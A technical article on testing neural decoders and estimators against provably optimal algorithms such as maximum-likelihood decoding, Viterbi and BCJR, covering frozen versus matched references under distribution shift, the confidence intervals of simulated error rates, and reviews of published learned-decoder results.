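# Testing learned components against provably optimal algorithms under distribution shift

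## Optimal references and what distribution shift does to them

For a few tasks, we can prove which algorithm is best, or at least the exact error rate that the best algorithm attains. Examples include recovering a message from a noisy radio signal and estimating a position from imprecise measurements. Engineers still train neural networks for these tasks, often because the best algorithm is too slow or needs a description of the noise that they do not have. Such a network is a learned component, meaning a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. The proven algorithm or error rate is an optimal reference. Comparing the two shows how much of the network's error is avoidable, which cannot be measured in most of machine learning. For example, nobody can work out how much of the error is avoidable when a classifier of photographs errs on 8 per cent of images. But if a decoder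 errs on 8 per cent of messages and the optimum errs on 5 per cent, further training can remove at most 3 percentage points.

Learned components often get worse under distribution shift, a difference between training and test conditions. An optimal algorithm can serve as a reference for measuring this decline, but its proof of optimality also assumes particular conditions. Once those conditions change, the algorithm may no longer be the best one, and a network that beats it may still be far from the best achievable performance.

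### Codes, channels and decoders

Many of the tasks with known optima belong to coding theory, the study of how to send data reliably through equipment that corrupts it. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, starts from a faulty disk drive that flips each stored bit with probability 0.1. An encoder adds redundancy before the data enters the drive, and a decoder uses it to infer the original data. The simplest scheme writes every bit three times, and the decoder takes a majority vote. The vote fails only when the drive flips at least two of the three bits, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. This reduces the error rate from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent, but the drive holds only a third as much data. A usable drive needs an error rate of about one in 10^15, and MacKay calculates that this would take some sixty copies of every bit.

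Block codes do better by protecting many bits together. An (n, k) code turns each message of k bits into a longer string of n bits, called a codeword. The 2^k codewords form the codebook, and k/n is the rate of the code. For example, the (7,4) Hamming code has sixteen codewords of seven bits, and it encodes the message 1000 as 1000101. Any two of its codewords differ in at least three places, so after a single flip the received string is still closer to the codeword that was sent than to any other, and the decoder can correct the error.

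In the standard model of a radio channel, the AWGN channel (additive white Gaussian noise), the transmitter sends each bit as −1 or +1 and the channel adds an independent Gaussian random number to each symbol. The receiver gets real numbers such as 1.7 or 0.05, whose size carries information as well as their sign. The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) is the logarithm of how much more probable +1 is than −1, given the received number r. For equally likely bits and noise of variance σ², it equals 2r/σ². With σ² = 1, a reading of 1.7 makes +1 about thirty times as probable as −1, while a reading of 0.05 makes the two almost equally probable. A decoder that first rounds every reading to a bit loses the information in its size.

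The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the strength of the signal relative to the noise, usually given in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which 3 dB is about a doubling and 10 dB is a factor of ten. Papers on codes mostly use Eb/N0, the energy per message bit divided by the density of the noise. The energy per message bit includes the energy of redundant symbols, so with threefold repetition it is the total energy of the three symbols sent for each bit.

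The two common error rates are the bit error rate (BER), which is the share of message bits that are decoded wrongly, and the frame error rate (FER), also called the block error rate, which is the share of blocks with at least one wrong message bit. A wrong block of k message bits has between 1 and k wrong bits, so the BER lies between FER/k and FER. Both rates normally fall steeply as the SNR rises. On a plot of error rate against SNR, the gap between a learned decoder and a reference can be measured as the vertical distance between their curves or as the horizontal distance, which is the extra SNR the learned decoder needs to reach the same error rate.

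### What an optimum is optimal for

Let x be a hidden quantity, such as a message or a position, let y be the observation, and let g be a rule that maps y to an answer. A loss function measures how bad the answer g(y) is when the truth is x. The risk of g is its expected loss under an assumed joint distribution of x and y, and the Bayes risk is the lowest risk that any rule can attain under that distribution. A rule that attains it is easy to find in principle, because each y can be treated separately. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of every possible x given y, and the best answer is the one with the least expected loss under those probabilities. For squared error, this is the mean of x given y. If every wrong answer has the same loss, it is the most probable x given y.

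A maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoder returns the most probable codeword given the received signal, and no decoder chooses the wrong codeword less often. A maximum-likelihood (ML) decoder returns the codeword under which the received signal is most probable, ignoring how common each codeword is. The two agree when all codewords are equally likely. MacKay assumes this for the majority vote, and also assumes that the drive flips zeros and ones equally often. If only 5 per cent of the stored bits are ones, the majority vote, which is the ML decoder, is still wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. A reading of 110 is 9 times as likely if the stored bit is a one, but zeros outnumber ones by 19 to 1, so the MAP decoder returns 0 for 110 and returns 1 only for 111. Its error rate is about 1.45 per cent, roughly half that of the majority vote.

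Curto, Itskov and colleagues (2012), in *Combinatorial neural codes from a mathematical coding theory perspective*, found in simulation that changing how often each codeword was sent, with the same codes and channels, reversed the ranking of ML decoding and an approximation to MAP decoding. They sent 10,000 codewords from each of 100 codes, modelled on the firing patterns of neurons, through a channel that flips zeros and ones at different rates. When codewords with few ones were more frequent, the MAP approximation beat ML decoding in every channel condition. When all codewords were equally frequent, ML decoding did better in every condition.

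Which rule is optimal also depends on the error measure. *On the Optimality of Single-label and Multi-label Neural Network Decoders* (Gültekin, Scheepers and colleagues, 2025) gives two optimal rules for the AWGN channel with equally likely codewords. The block-wise rule, which minimises the FER, multiplies each received number by the corresponding symbol of a candidate codeword, adds up the products, and chooses the codeword with the largest sum. The bit-wise rule, which minimises the BER, takes each message bit in turn, adds up the probabilities of the received signal under all codewords where that bit is 0, does the same for 1, and chooses the value with the larger total. The two rules can give different answers. If, given the signal, the message is 00 with probability 0.4, 11 with probability 0.3 and 10 with probability 0.3, the block-wise rule answers 00. But the first bit is 1 with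 probability 0.6 and the second is 0 with probability 0.7, so the bit-wise rule answers 10. That answer has 0.7 wrong bits on average, against 0.9 for 00, but it is the right message only 30 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent for 00. A network trained to get bits right could therefore beat the block-wise optimum on BER and lose to it on FER.

These references are optimal on average over an assumed distribution. They can still be wrong on a particular block, where a decoder that is worse on average may be right. Majority vote, for instance, is wrong whenever two bits in a triplet are flipped. A few tasks have a stronger reference that is optimal on every input. If a computer has exhaustively searched a chess ending, the stored result for each position is correct no matter how often that position arises. The reference therefore stays correct when the distribution of positions shifts,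 and any new errors come from the learned component.

### Exact optima, near-optimal algorithms and bounds

A direct maximum-likelihood (ML) decoder compares the received signal with every codeword. Each additional message bit doubles the number of codewords, so 64 message bits give about 1.8 × 10^19. Gültekin and colleagues show that a fixed network with one unit per codeword carries out ML decoding exactly without training, and they put its limit at about 32 message bits. Some codes have a structure that permits a shortcut, which the Viterbi and BCJR algorithms exploit for convolutional codes. For most other codes, tests have to use a near-optimal reference instead of the optimum.

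*Efficient Error-Correcting Codes in the Short Blocklength Regime* (Coşkun, Durisi and colleagues, 2018) describes ordered statistics decoding, a popular decoding algorithm. The decoder ranks the received values by reliability and reads off bits at the k most reliable positions, skipping any that the others already determine. It then tries every pattern of up to t errors among those bits, completes each attempt to a full codeword, and keeps the codeword that fits the signal best. For a (128,64) code of the BCH family, t = 3 means 43,745 candidates and t = 4 means 679,121. At a block error rate of about 10^-4, the decoder with t = 4 comes within 0.1 dB of an estimate of what the best code of that size could do. With t = 3, the gap is about 0.5 dB. The same learned decoder would therefore look about 0.4 dB better when compared with t = 3 than with t = 4.

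An algorithm can also be exact on some problems and approximate on others. The sum-product algorithm, also known as belief propagation, passes probabilities along a graph that represents the code. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The sum-product algorithm* describes it as finite and exact on graphs without cycles, and as iterative and approximate on graphs with cycles. In coding it often works very well even on graphs with cycles, but this is an empirical finding about particular codes, and a network that beats belief propagation on such a graph has not beaten an optimal algorithm.

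A bound does not come with an algorithm. For n = 128 and k = 64, Coşkun and colleagues report that the lowest Eb/N0 at which any code can reach a block error rate of 10^-6 lies between 3.5 and 3.7 dB. No code and decoder of that size can reach this error rate below 3.5 dB. A random-coding argument proves that some code can reach it at 3.7 dB, but does not produce a usable one. Both figures concern the best possible code, while a learned decoder usually works with a given code. If the decoder is 1 dB from the bound, part of that gap may be due to the code, and only maximum-likelihood decoding of the same code, or a close approximation to it, can show how much.

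### The frozen and the matched reference

Under distribution shift, two algorithms could be called optimal. The frozen reference is optimal for the training conditions and is applied unchanged after the shift. The matched reference is optimal for the shifted conditions and is given those conditions. Information theorists make the same distinction between mismatched and matched estimators.

A quantity x has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1). An instrument returns y = x + n, where the noise n is independent of x and also N(0,1). The task is to estimate x from y with the least mean squared error. The prior and the measurement are equally informative, so the best estimate is y/2, halfway between the prior mean of 0 and the reading. An estimate of the form ay has error (a − 1)x + an, with mean square (a − 1)² + a², which is smallest at a = 1/2, where it equals 0.5. For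 normal distributions, no rule of any other form does better. If a badly trained network simply returns y, its error is n, with mean square 1, twice the optimal value.

Move the prior mean to 3 and leave everything else alone. The mean of x² is now 3² + 1 = 10.

- The frozen reference still answers y/2. Its error is (n − x)/2, with mean square (1 + 10)/4 = 2.75.
- The matched reference answers (y + 3)/2, halfway between the reading and the new mean. Its mean squared error is 0.5, as before.
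- The learned rule still answers y, and its mean squared error is still 1.

The network's error is still 1 after the shift, twice that of the true optimum. It is now little more than a third of the frozen reference's error, but only because the reference, which was optimal before the shift, has become worse. Reporting only that comparison could make the network seem robust, or even better than the theoretical optimum. For a prior mean of m, the frozen reference's error is 0.5 + m²/4, which exceeds the network's once m is above about 1.41, so an experimenter can make the network win by choosing a large enough shift.

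The price of freezing follows a general law, and it does not depend on the learned component at all. Venkat and Weissman (2011), in *Pointwise Relations between Information and Estimation in Gaussian Noise*, present it as an identity due to Verdú. Take the mismatched estimator's squared error minus the matched one's, add this excess up over all SNRs from zero to the working value, and halve the total. The result equals the relative entropy between the true distribution of the observation and the assumed one, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Here the observation is really N(3,2) and the frozen reference assumes N(0,2), which gives a relative entropy of 3²/(2 × 2) = 2.25. On the other side, the excess at SNR γ is 9/(1 + γ)², and half its integral from 0 to 1 is again 2.25. (The excess at the working point, 2.75 − 0.5, is 2.25 as well, but that is a coincidence of this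 example.)

Recent work has extended the result. *Conservation Laws for Diffusion Models* (2026) recovers the version for unlimited SNR, where the relative entropy is between the two priors themselves (4.5 in the example). *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) bounds the excess risk from a wrong prior when the observation is not simply the sum of the hidden quantity and the noise. *Information, Estimation, and Prediction for Discrete Memoryless Channels via Poissonization* (2026) treats discrete channels and allows the assumed channel to be wrong along with the prior, and relative entropy accounts for the excess loss there too.

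The matched reference correctly measures what is attainable when the new prior mean, 3, is known. With a single reading and no information about the prior mean, no rule can guarantee a mean squared error below 1 for every possible mean. Answering y gives an error of exactly 1 whatever the mean is, so the badly trained network is optimal by the minimax criterion, which ranks rules by their worst case. If earlier readings from the new conditions are available, a lower error is possible. The average of j such readings estimates the new mean, and using it in place of 3 gives an error of 0.5 + 1/(2j), or 0.55 after ten readings. A component that has access to those ten readings and still has an error of 1 has gained nothing from them. The Kalman filter, the standard reference for tracking, repeatedly applies the same kind of weighted average to a quantity that moves.

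### Kinds of shift

The most common shift in tests of decoders is a change of noise level. One of the networks that Gültekin and colleagues examine, for example, was trained at an Eb/N0 of 0 dB and then used across a range of values. This shift does not change the block-wise optimal decoder, which chooses the codeword with the largest sum of products, because that rule does not contain the noise variance. A reference frozen at the training noise level is therefore the same decoder as one matched to the test level. The bit-wise rule does contain the variance, but when Gültekin and colleagues fixed it at its value for 4 dB and decoded the (7,4) Hamming code at all the other levels, the BER was virtually the same as with the correct variance.

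Testers also give a component longer blocks or sequences than it was trained on. An algorithm defined by a rule for each step usually stays optimal at any length, so the same reference serves for both conditions. Changing the noise distribution does more damage to the frozen reference. If the noise changes from Gaussian to one with occasional huge spikes, the frozen decoder still weights each reading in proportion to its size, so one spike can outweigh many good readings. The matched decoder discounts the spike. Testers may also change the task itself, for example by drawing the functions in a regression problem from a different family. The frozen reference may then be solving the old problem, and the optimum for the new one may be unknown.

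Lastly, multiplying every received number by the same positive constant leaves the block-wise ML decision unchanged, because it scales all the sums equally. But in the estimation example, a wider spread of the hidden quantity greatly increases the frozen reference's error. The table gives mean squared errors for that example under three shifts, each applied alone.

| Test conditions | Frozen reference (y/2) | Matched reference | Learned rule (y) |
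|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Prior mean 3 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Noise variance 4 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| Prior standard deviation 10 | 25.25 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The same learned rule is nearly perfect in the last row and five times worse than the optimum in the row above it. The values in the matched column also change. Noisier readings make the problem itself harder, so part of any rise in a component's error may be unavoidable, and we can't tell how much from the raw error rate alone.

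### The sampling error of a measured error rate

The errors in the table are exact because they come from algebraic formulas. Most decoders have no such formula, so researchers estimate the FER by simulating blocks and counting failures. *Minimum-Variance Importance-Sampling Bernoulli Estimator for Fast Simulation of Linear Block Codes* (Romano and Ciuonzo, 2013) gives the precision of this estimate. If the true rate is P and the simulation runs N blocks, the standard error relative to P is about 1/√(PN). PN is the expected number of failures, so 100 failures give a relative error of about 10 per cent. At an FER of 1 in 100,000, reaching 100 failures takes about ten million blocks for one decoder at one SNR.

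Ten per cent here is one standard error, and the usual 95 per cent confidence interval extends about twice that far on either side. Hamkins (2015), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates Observed in Coded Communications Systems*, calculates that after 100 observed failures the interval runs from 0.81 to 1.22 times the measured rate. Narrowing it to 10 per cent either way takes about 400 failures, or forty million blocks in the same example. If w blocks produce no errors, the FER is below 4/w with 95 per cent confidence. Stopping at the first failure gives an estimate that is on average more than ten times too high when the true rate is below one in a million.

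Current practice with learned decoders is near the lower of these standards. *Spectral-Aligned Pruning for Universal Error-Correcting Code Transformers* (2026) uses at least 100,000 blocks per point and continues until it has more than 100 failures or exhausts its simulation budget. One of its points has about 101 failures and an FER of 5.01 × 10^-5, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.12 to 6.09 × 10^-5. The stated interval for the BER at the same point is much tighter, about 11 per cent either way, because the calculation treats about 302 bit errors as separate events. Hamkins warns against this because bit errors cluster inside failed blocks. The 302 wrong bits therefore provide no more independent evidence than the 101 blocks containing them, and the true uncertainty of the BER is at least as large as that of the FER.

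The measured gap between two decoders includes the uncertainty in both measurements. Suppose one decoder fails on 100 blocks and another on 120, each in its own simulation of the same length. The difference of 20 has a standard error of about 15, so it is very little evidence that the decoders differ. Now suppose both decoders process the same noisy blocks and both fail on 95 of them. The comparison then depends on the 5 blocks that only the first decoder gets wrong and the 25 that only the second does, which show a clear difference with the same number of simulated blocks.

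## Recurrent decoders for convolutional codes, tested against Viterbi and BCJR

For convolutional codes, the Viterbi and BCJR algorithms find the exact optimum in time proportional to the message length, so researchers can compare a learned decoder with the optimum on long blocks as well as short ones. Kim, Jiang and colleagues (2018) made this comparison in *Communication Algorithms via Deep Learning* using a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from each step of a sequence to the next. They trained it on blocks of 100 bits, and it decoded blocks of 10,000 bits about as well as the optimum.

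### The code and its trellis

A convolutional encoder reads the message one bit at a time and keeps a short memory. In the main example of Kim and colleagues, the memory consists of two bits, s1 and s2, which both start at 0. For each message bit b, the encoder sends b itself and a check bit, b ⊕ s1, where ⊕ is addition without carrying (so 1 ⊕ 1 = 0). It then replaces the memory (s1, s2) with (b ⊕ s1 ⊕ s2, s1). The encoder sends two bits for each message bit, so the rate is 1/2. The code is called recursive because the old memory feeds back into the new one. The memory has four possible states, and the table lists every step the encoder can take.

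| State (s1 s2) | If b = 0 | If b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | sends 00, moves to 00 | sends 11, moves to 10 |
| 10 | sends 01, moves to 11 | sends 10, moves to 01 |
| 01 | sends 00, moves to 10 | sends 11, moves to 00 |
| 11 | sends 01, moves to 01 | sends 10, moves to 11 |

A trellis is a drawing of this table over time, with a column of four states for each step and arrows from each column to the next. Every message is a path through it from left to right. The number of paths doubles with each message bit, but the number of states stays at four. Both algorithms rely on this, and on the fact that what can happen after a state does not depend on how the path got there.

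### Viterbi and BCJR in numbers

Suppose the message has three bits and the noise variance is 1. The transmitter sends 0 as −1 and 1 as +1, and the receiver gets the pairs (0.3, 0.2), (−1.0, −0.1) and (0.6, 0.5). An arrow's score is the sum of the two received numbers, each multiplied by the corresponding symbol that the transmitter would have sent for that arrow. The likelihood of a path is proportional to e raised to the sum of its arrows' scores.

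The Viterbi algorithm finds the path with the highest total. In the first step, b = 0 scores −0.5 and b = 1 scores 0.5. After the second step there are four paths, each in a different state. Labelled by their message bits so far, their totals are 0.6 for 00, −1.6 for 01, 1.4 for 10 and −0.4 for 11. In the third step, two paths meet in every state. The algorithm keeps the one with the higher total and drops the other, which can never overtake it because any continuation adds the same amount to both.

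| Final state | Messages whose paths meet there, with scores | Viterbi keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000 (−0.5) and 111 (0.7) | 111 |
| 10 | 001 (1.7) and 110 (−1.5) | 001 |
| 01 | 011 (−1.5) and 100 (1.3) | 100 |
| 11 | 010 (−1.7) and 101 (1.5) | 101 |

In a longer message the algorithm would continue from these four survivors, so the work per step never grows. Here the message ends, and the answer is 001, which has a probability of 32 per cent given the received numbers.

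Bahl, Cocke and colleagues (1974) published the BCJR algorithm, named after their initials, in *Optimal Decoding of Linear Codes for Minimizing Symbol Error Rate*. It adds up the likelihoods of paths, whereas Viterbi chooses between paths. Yang, Du and Jiang (2022), in *Online Learning of Trellis Diagram Using Neural Network for Robust Detection*, write BCJR with three quantities. The forward weight α of a state is the total likelihood of all paths that lead to it from the left. Its backward weight β is the total likelihood of everything that can follow it. Each arrow has a weight γ. The total weight of all paths that use an arrow is the product of α at its start, its own γ, and β at its end. One pass from left to right computes every α, and one pass from right to left computes every β.

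For the first message bit there are only two arrows, and α is 1 for both. The arrow for b = 0 has γ = e^−0.5 = 0.61 and leads to state 00, where the backward pass gives β = 10.7, so the product αγβ is 6.5. The arrow for b = 1 has γ = e^0.5 = 1.65 and leads to state 10, where β is 6.3, so the product is 10.4. The probability that the first bit is 1 is therefore 10.4/16.9, or 62 per cent. The same calculation gives 16 per cent for the second bit and 72 per cent for the third, so BCJR decodes the message as 101.

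The two algorithms disagree because the most likely path starts with 0, while several other likely paths start with 1 and have a higher combined probability. The BCJR answer has 0.82 wrong bits on average, compared with 1.05 for Viterbi's. But it is the right message only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for Viterbi's.

Yang and colleagues point out that the channel affects both algorithms only through the likelihood of a received value for a given arrow. Replacing that function alone therefore turns a frozen reference into a matched one. With Gaussian noise, only BCJR needs the variance. If it assumed a variance of 0.25 in the example, all the scores would be four times as large, the best path would outweigh all the others combined, and BCJR would output 001, as Viterbi does.

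### Which algorithm is optimal for which error rate

With equally likely messages, Viterbi minimises the FER and BCJR minimises the BER. Papers on learned decoders often get this wrong. Kim and colleagues swap the two in their introduction but state them correctly in the main text. *MIND* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2019), which presents a neural decoder that adapts to new channels from a few samples, credits Viterbi with optimal BER and repeats the swap in its appendix. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence-based Processing in Communications* (Tandler, Dörner and colleagues, 2019) also treats Viterbi's BER as the lowest achievable, as do the university lecture notes *Viterbi Decoding of Convolutional Codes*.

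The mistake makes a reported gap look smaller than it is. A network that outputs a separate probability for each bit approximates BCJR, so it may beat Viterbi on BER. Tandler and colleagues, for instance, divide the network's BER by Viterbi's at eight SNRs from 0 to 3.5 dB and average the ratios. They read a value of 1 as optimal, but BCJR would score 1 or less. Comparing a network's FER with BCJR's understates the gap in the same way.

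In weak noise, one path usually outweighs all the others, so the two algorithms nearly always agree and the mistake has little effect. It matters more in strong noise, around 0 dB, which is where these researchers train their networks.

### Training on 100 bits and testing on 10,000

The network of Kim and colleagues has two layers of gated recurrent units, a standard type of recurrent cell. Each layer runs through the received sequence in both directions, much like the two passes of BCJR, and a final unit gives the probability that each message bit is 1. Both the second layer and the second direction were necessary. At 4 dB the network had a BER of 0.00128, compared with 0.0179 for two layers running in one direction only and 0.0140 for a single bidirectional layer. In the worked example, too, the decision on the first bit depends on what arrives later. Adding a third, fourth or fifth layer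 made almost no difference.

The training set consisted of 12,000 random 100-bit messages, encoded and with Gaussian noise added. The SNR here is −10 log₁₀ σ², so 0 dB means a noise variance of 1, and for a rate-1/2 code this SNR equals Eb/N0. The recurrent decoder's BER matched the optimum at almost every SNR, both on new 100-bit blocks and on blocks of 10,000 bits, a hundred times longer than any in training.

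This result involves less of a shift in SNR than it appears to. For test SNRs below a threshold near 0 dB, they trained at the same noise level they tested on, so training and test noise differed only above the threshold. An experiment in their appendix separates training and test noise more cleanly. They trained a network on another four-state code, using only 100-bit blocks at 0 dB, and tested it over a range of SNRs at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 bits. Both BER and FER were as good as the optimum. An eight-state code gave similar results, but required a network twice as wide and 48,000 training blocks of 500 bits.

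Changing the SNR is a mild test. The network receives only the noisy values, whereas a matched BCJR decoder also receives the noise level. But a wrong variance hardly hurt the bit-wise rule that Gültekin and colleagues tried on the Hamming code, so a BCJR decoder with a fixed noise variance might pass the same test.

Because the reference is exact, we can infer a good deal about a network's individual decisions from a small gap in BER. If BCJR gives a bit a probability p of being 1, deciding against BCJR raises the expected number of errors by |2p − 1|. This is 0.23 for the first bit of the worked example and 0.98 for a bit with p = 0.99. A network whose BER is almost optimal must therefore match BCJR's decision on nearly every bit for which p is close to 0 or 1, at least for typical signals. Kim and colleagues conclude that the network "learned" the Viterbi and BCJR algorithms. The error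 rates support the claim that it makes the same decisions as BCJR, but they do not show that it computes them in the same way. Rare signals hardly affect an average, so the error rates are also weak evidence of how the network handles them.

### Why matching the training noise to the test noise did worse

It would seem natural to train a decoder at the SNR where it will work. Kim and colleagues found this unreliable and proposed training at

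SNR_train = min{SNR_test, 10 log₁₀(2^(2r) − 1)},

where r is the rate of the code. The second term is the Shannon limit for a Gaussian channel, the lowest SNR at which reliable communication at rate r is possible. It comes from setting r equal to the channel capacity, ½ log₂(1 + SNR), and solving for the SNR. For rate 1/2 it is 0 dB, for rate 1/3 it is −2.3 dB and for rate 1/7 it is −6.6 dB.

Their explanation is that a decoder learns most from signals near the boundary between two answers. These signals are common when the test SNR is low, so matched training works well. At a high SNR, nearly every training example is easy. The 12,000 training blocks contain 1.2 million message bits. At an SNR where the optimal BER is one in a million, the optimal decoder would get about one of those bits wrong, leaving almost nothing to learn from. At a BER between 1 and 10 per cent, it would get 12,000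 to 120,000 wrong.

Kim and colleagues call the formula a crude estimate, but for rates from 1/2 down to 1/7 the best training SNR differed from it only by a small offset. Tandler and colleagues found a similar rule by experiment, which was to train at an SNR where the code's BER is between 10^-1 and 10^-2. For most of their codes this meant 1 to 1.5 dB. But the rate cannot be the only factor, because in *On Deep Learning-Based Channel Decoding*, Gruber, Cammerer and colleagues (2017) chose 1 dB for one code and 4 dB for another of the same rate and length. They describe the choice as a compromise, since a network trained without noise never learns to handle it, and one trained on almost pure noise cannot learn the code.

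Here a difference between training and test conditions improves the result. When a decoder trained at high SNR has a gap at high SNR, the cause may therefore be too few hard training examples, and training under conditions different from the test may fix it.

### Unseen codewords and longer blocks

Gruber and colleagues worked with much smaller codes, with 8 message bits, 16 transmitted bits and only 256 codewords. They compared a polar code, whose codewords come from a simple rule, with a code whose codewords they picked at random. Their decoder was a feed-forward network that takes in the whole block at once and has hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units. Networks of this kind, trained on all 256 codewords with fresh noise each time, could match the optimal decoder's BER on both codes, although the random code needed a larger network or more training.

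They then trained the network on only part of the codebook and tested it on the rest. With the random code, it failed on almost every codeword it had not been trained on. It did decode unseen codewords of the polar code, but its FER stayed above the optimum. Larger networks could not decode unseen codewords even with the polar code.

Kim and colleagues cite this work for the finding that a network exposed to nearly 90 per cent of a polar code's codewords performs poorly on the others. *Learning from the Syndrome* (2018) emphasizes the difference between the codes and notes that the failure was much less pronounced for the polar code. The summaries differ because the polar result is poor compared with the optimum but encouraging compared with the random code, where the network learned nothing it could transfer.

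A random test split would have hidden all of this. If we generate noisy signals from all 256 codewords and set some of these signals aside for testing, every test codeword also occurs in training with different noise. A network can then pass the test by memorising 256 regions of the signal space, and for the random code such a network matches the optimum. Only testing on codewords left out of training shows whether the network has learned anything about the rule that generates the code.

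For a convolutional code with 100-bit messages there are 2^100 possible messages, so practically every test message is new even under a random split. But nearly all the short pieces of the test codewords had occurred in training. Kim and colleagues stress that 12,000 examples were enough for a code with 2^10,000 codewords, a contrast that overstates how new the test signals are. According to a rule of thumb in Tandler and colleagues, a message bit affects the received sequence over about 5 × (memory length + 1) steps, which is 15 for the four-state code. With 2^15 message patterns of that length and four starting states, there are 131,072 combinations. The training set contains about a million 15-step windows, so each combination occurs about eight times on average. A stricter test would leave some local pattern, such as five ones in a row, out of the training data.

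The length test can expose two faults that testing on more blocks of 100 bits would miss. A network could do well on short blocks partly by relying on the known starting state or on a bit's position. In a block of 100 bits, 30 per cent are within 15 steps of an end, against 0.3 per cent in a block of 10,000. The network's internal state could also drift after a few hundred steps. Its success at 10,000 bits is good evidence against both faults, and makes a strong case that it applies one local rule at every position.

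BCJR remains optimal for the longer blocks, but BER is more informative than FER at this length. At the 4 dB BER of 0.00128, a block of 10,000 bits contains about 13 wrong bits on average. Nearly every block then fails whichever decoder is used, so FER can no longer distinguish a good decoder from a mediocre one.

### BCJR as a teacher

Kim and colleagues also used BCJR to train the network. Their training target for each position was the probability that BCJR computes from the received signal, instead of the usual true message bit. They minimised the squared difference between the network's output and this probability.

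Training on BCJR posteriors and training on the true message bits have the same optimal output. In the worked example, the first bit has a probability of 0.62 of being 1. Over many such signals the true bit is 1 in 62 per cent of cases, so the output with the smallest mean squared error is 0.62. BCJR gives the network this number directly, whereas a network trained on the true bits has to learn it by averaging zeros and ones over many examples. Training on posteriors should therefore take fewer examples without changing the best possible result. This agrees with the reported result for convolutional codes, where training on plain message bits gave the same final BER.

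If the network had needed BCJR's posteriors, it would only have learned to imitate BCJR, and the method could be used only where someone already has the optimal algorithm. But the network can learn from the true bits alone, which are available for any code and any channel that can be simulated or measured. The true bits also remain correct labels if BCJR assumes the wrong noise distribution, whereas a network trained on BCJR's posteriors will learn its mistakes. Kim and colleagues built a decoder for turbo codes, which combine two convolutional codes, from networks trained in this way.

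### Larger memories and a shortened Viterbi decoder

A code with four states is an easy case. Tandler and colleagues trained bidirectional recurrent networks on six codes with memories from 1 to 10 bits (2 to 1,024 states). Up to memory 6, the size used in Wi-Fi, the networks came very close to Viterbi's BER. At memories 8 and 10 they fell short by several decibels, and about two days of training did not close the gap. The difference between Viterbi and BCJR is far too small to explain this gap, so the networks failed to learn to decode these codes well.

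Even at memory 6, the network needed a special training method. When it trained on ordinary random messages, its BER stayed at 0.5, no better than guessing. Tandler and colleagues got it to learn by starting with messages that contained few ones and gradually raising the share to half. Because the optimum for each code was known, they could tell that the fault was in the training and not in the code. Otherwise, they might have attributed the poor BER at memory 10, which was several decibels from the optimum, to the difficulty of the problem.

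Yan and Dai (2025), in *Decoding for Punctured Convolutional and Turbo Codes*, trained a bidirectional recurrent network on 120-bit messages with the Wi-Fi code and its higher-rate versions, in which the transmitter leaves out some of the encoded bits. They report that the network's performance was comparable to Viterbi's at 120 bits. At 960 bits and a bit error rate of 10^-4, the network beat Viterbi by more than 1 dB at every rate, including 5/6, which they had left out of the fine-tuning.

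Yan and Dai attribute the gain to a limit in their Viterbi decoder. Instead of waiting for the end of the message, practical decoders follow the best path backwards after a fixed number of steps, called the traceback depth, and commit to the oldest bit. Yan and Dai used a depth of 120, so their decoder considered the whole of a 120-bit message but only part of a longer one. This explanation is doubtful, at least for the rate of 1/2, where the rule of thumb gives a depth of only 35 steps. Still, their Viterbi decoder probably did get worse on longer messages. Each bit depends mainly on its neighbourhood, so an exact decoder's BER should change little between 120 and 960 bits, and a network that only equals Viterbi on short messages is unlikely to beat an exact decoder by 1 dB on long ones. Running BCJR over the full block would settle the question, because no decoder can have a lower BER.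 Without that test, the result shows only that the network beat one implementation of Viterbi.

Yan and Dai also tested the network, trained only with Gaussian noise, on a simulated fading channel, where the signal strength varies. It beat the conventional decoders by more than 5 dB in many settings, and even beat those given perfect channel information. But the formula that produced the confidence values for all the decoders includes neither the noise level nor the strength of the fading. A matched decoder would give more weight to strongly received symbols than to weak ones, but these values lack the information needed to do so. The conventional decoders were therefore mismatched to the fading channel, even when the earlier stages of the receiver had exact channel information.

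### Insertions and deletions

More recent work applies BCJR to a harder channel, DNA storage, where data are read back as several noisy copies that may have missing or extra symbols. One deletion shifts every later symbol, so the decoder must work out its position in the sequence as well as which symbols are wrong. A marker code helps by inserting a known pattern at regular intervals, such as 001 after every six bits. BCJR can still run on a trellis, but the states now represent the drift, which is the number of insertions minus deletions so far.

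Streit, Weindel and Heckel (2025), in *Transformer-Based Decoding in Concatenated Coding Schemes Under Synchronization Errors*, trained a decoder for this channel called BCJRFormer. It is a transformer, a network in which each position can draw directly on all the others, with about 700,000 parameters. Its input is a table of likelihoods from BCJR, which shows how well the received symbol fits each position at each possible drift. The network learns to replace the rest of the algorithm, the forward and backward passes. For single copies with codewords of 144 and 291 bits, its BER closely matched BCJR's at all the insertion and deletion rates tested.

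The reason to use such a network is to reduce computation. With M copies, BCJR has to track every combination of drifts, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with M. Streit and colleagues ran BCJR for up to three copies, and at three the computation limited them to a tenth of the usual number of test codewords. The network's computation grows with the square of M, and its BER kept falling as they added copies. Beyond three copies, they had no optimum to compare it with, so it is unknown how far the network's BER remains from optimal.

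None of these tests changes the channel between training and use. Streit and colleagues trained separate models for the different insertion and deletion rates and tested each at the rates it was trained on. Another model performed as well with a varying number of copies as models trained for a fixed number, but its training data already included that variation. A length test like that of Kim and colleagues would require changing the network's design, because it learns a separate encoding for each position and has none for positions beyond its training length.

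The test closest to a distribution shift uses two unusual sequences in the four-letter alphabet of DNA, one all zeros and one alternating. The all-zeros sequence is much easier, because deleting a symbol leaves the rest looking the same. Over about 41 million transmissions of each sequence, the network and BCJR had similar overall error rates, though each did better at some positions. The network can do better than BCJR at some positions because BCJR is optimal only on average over random sequences.

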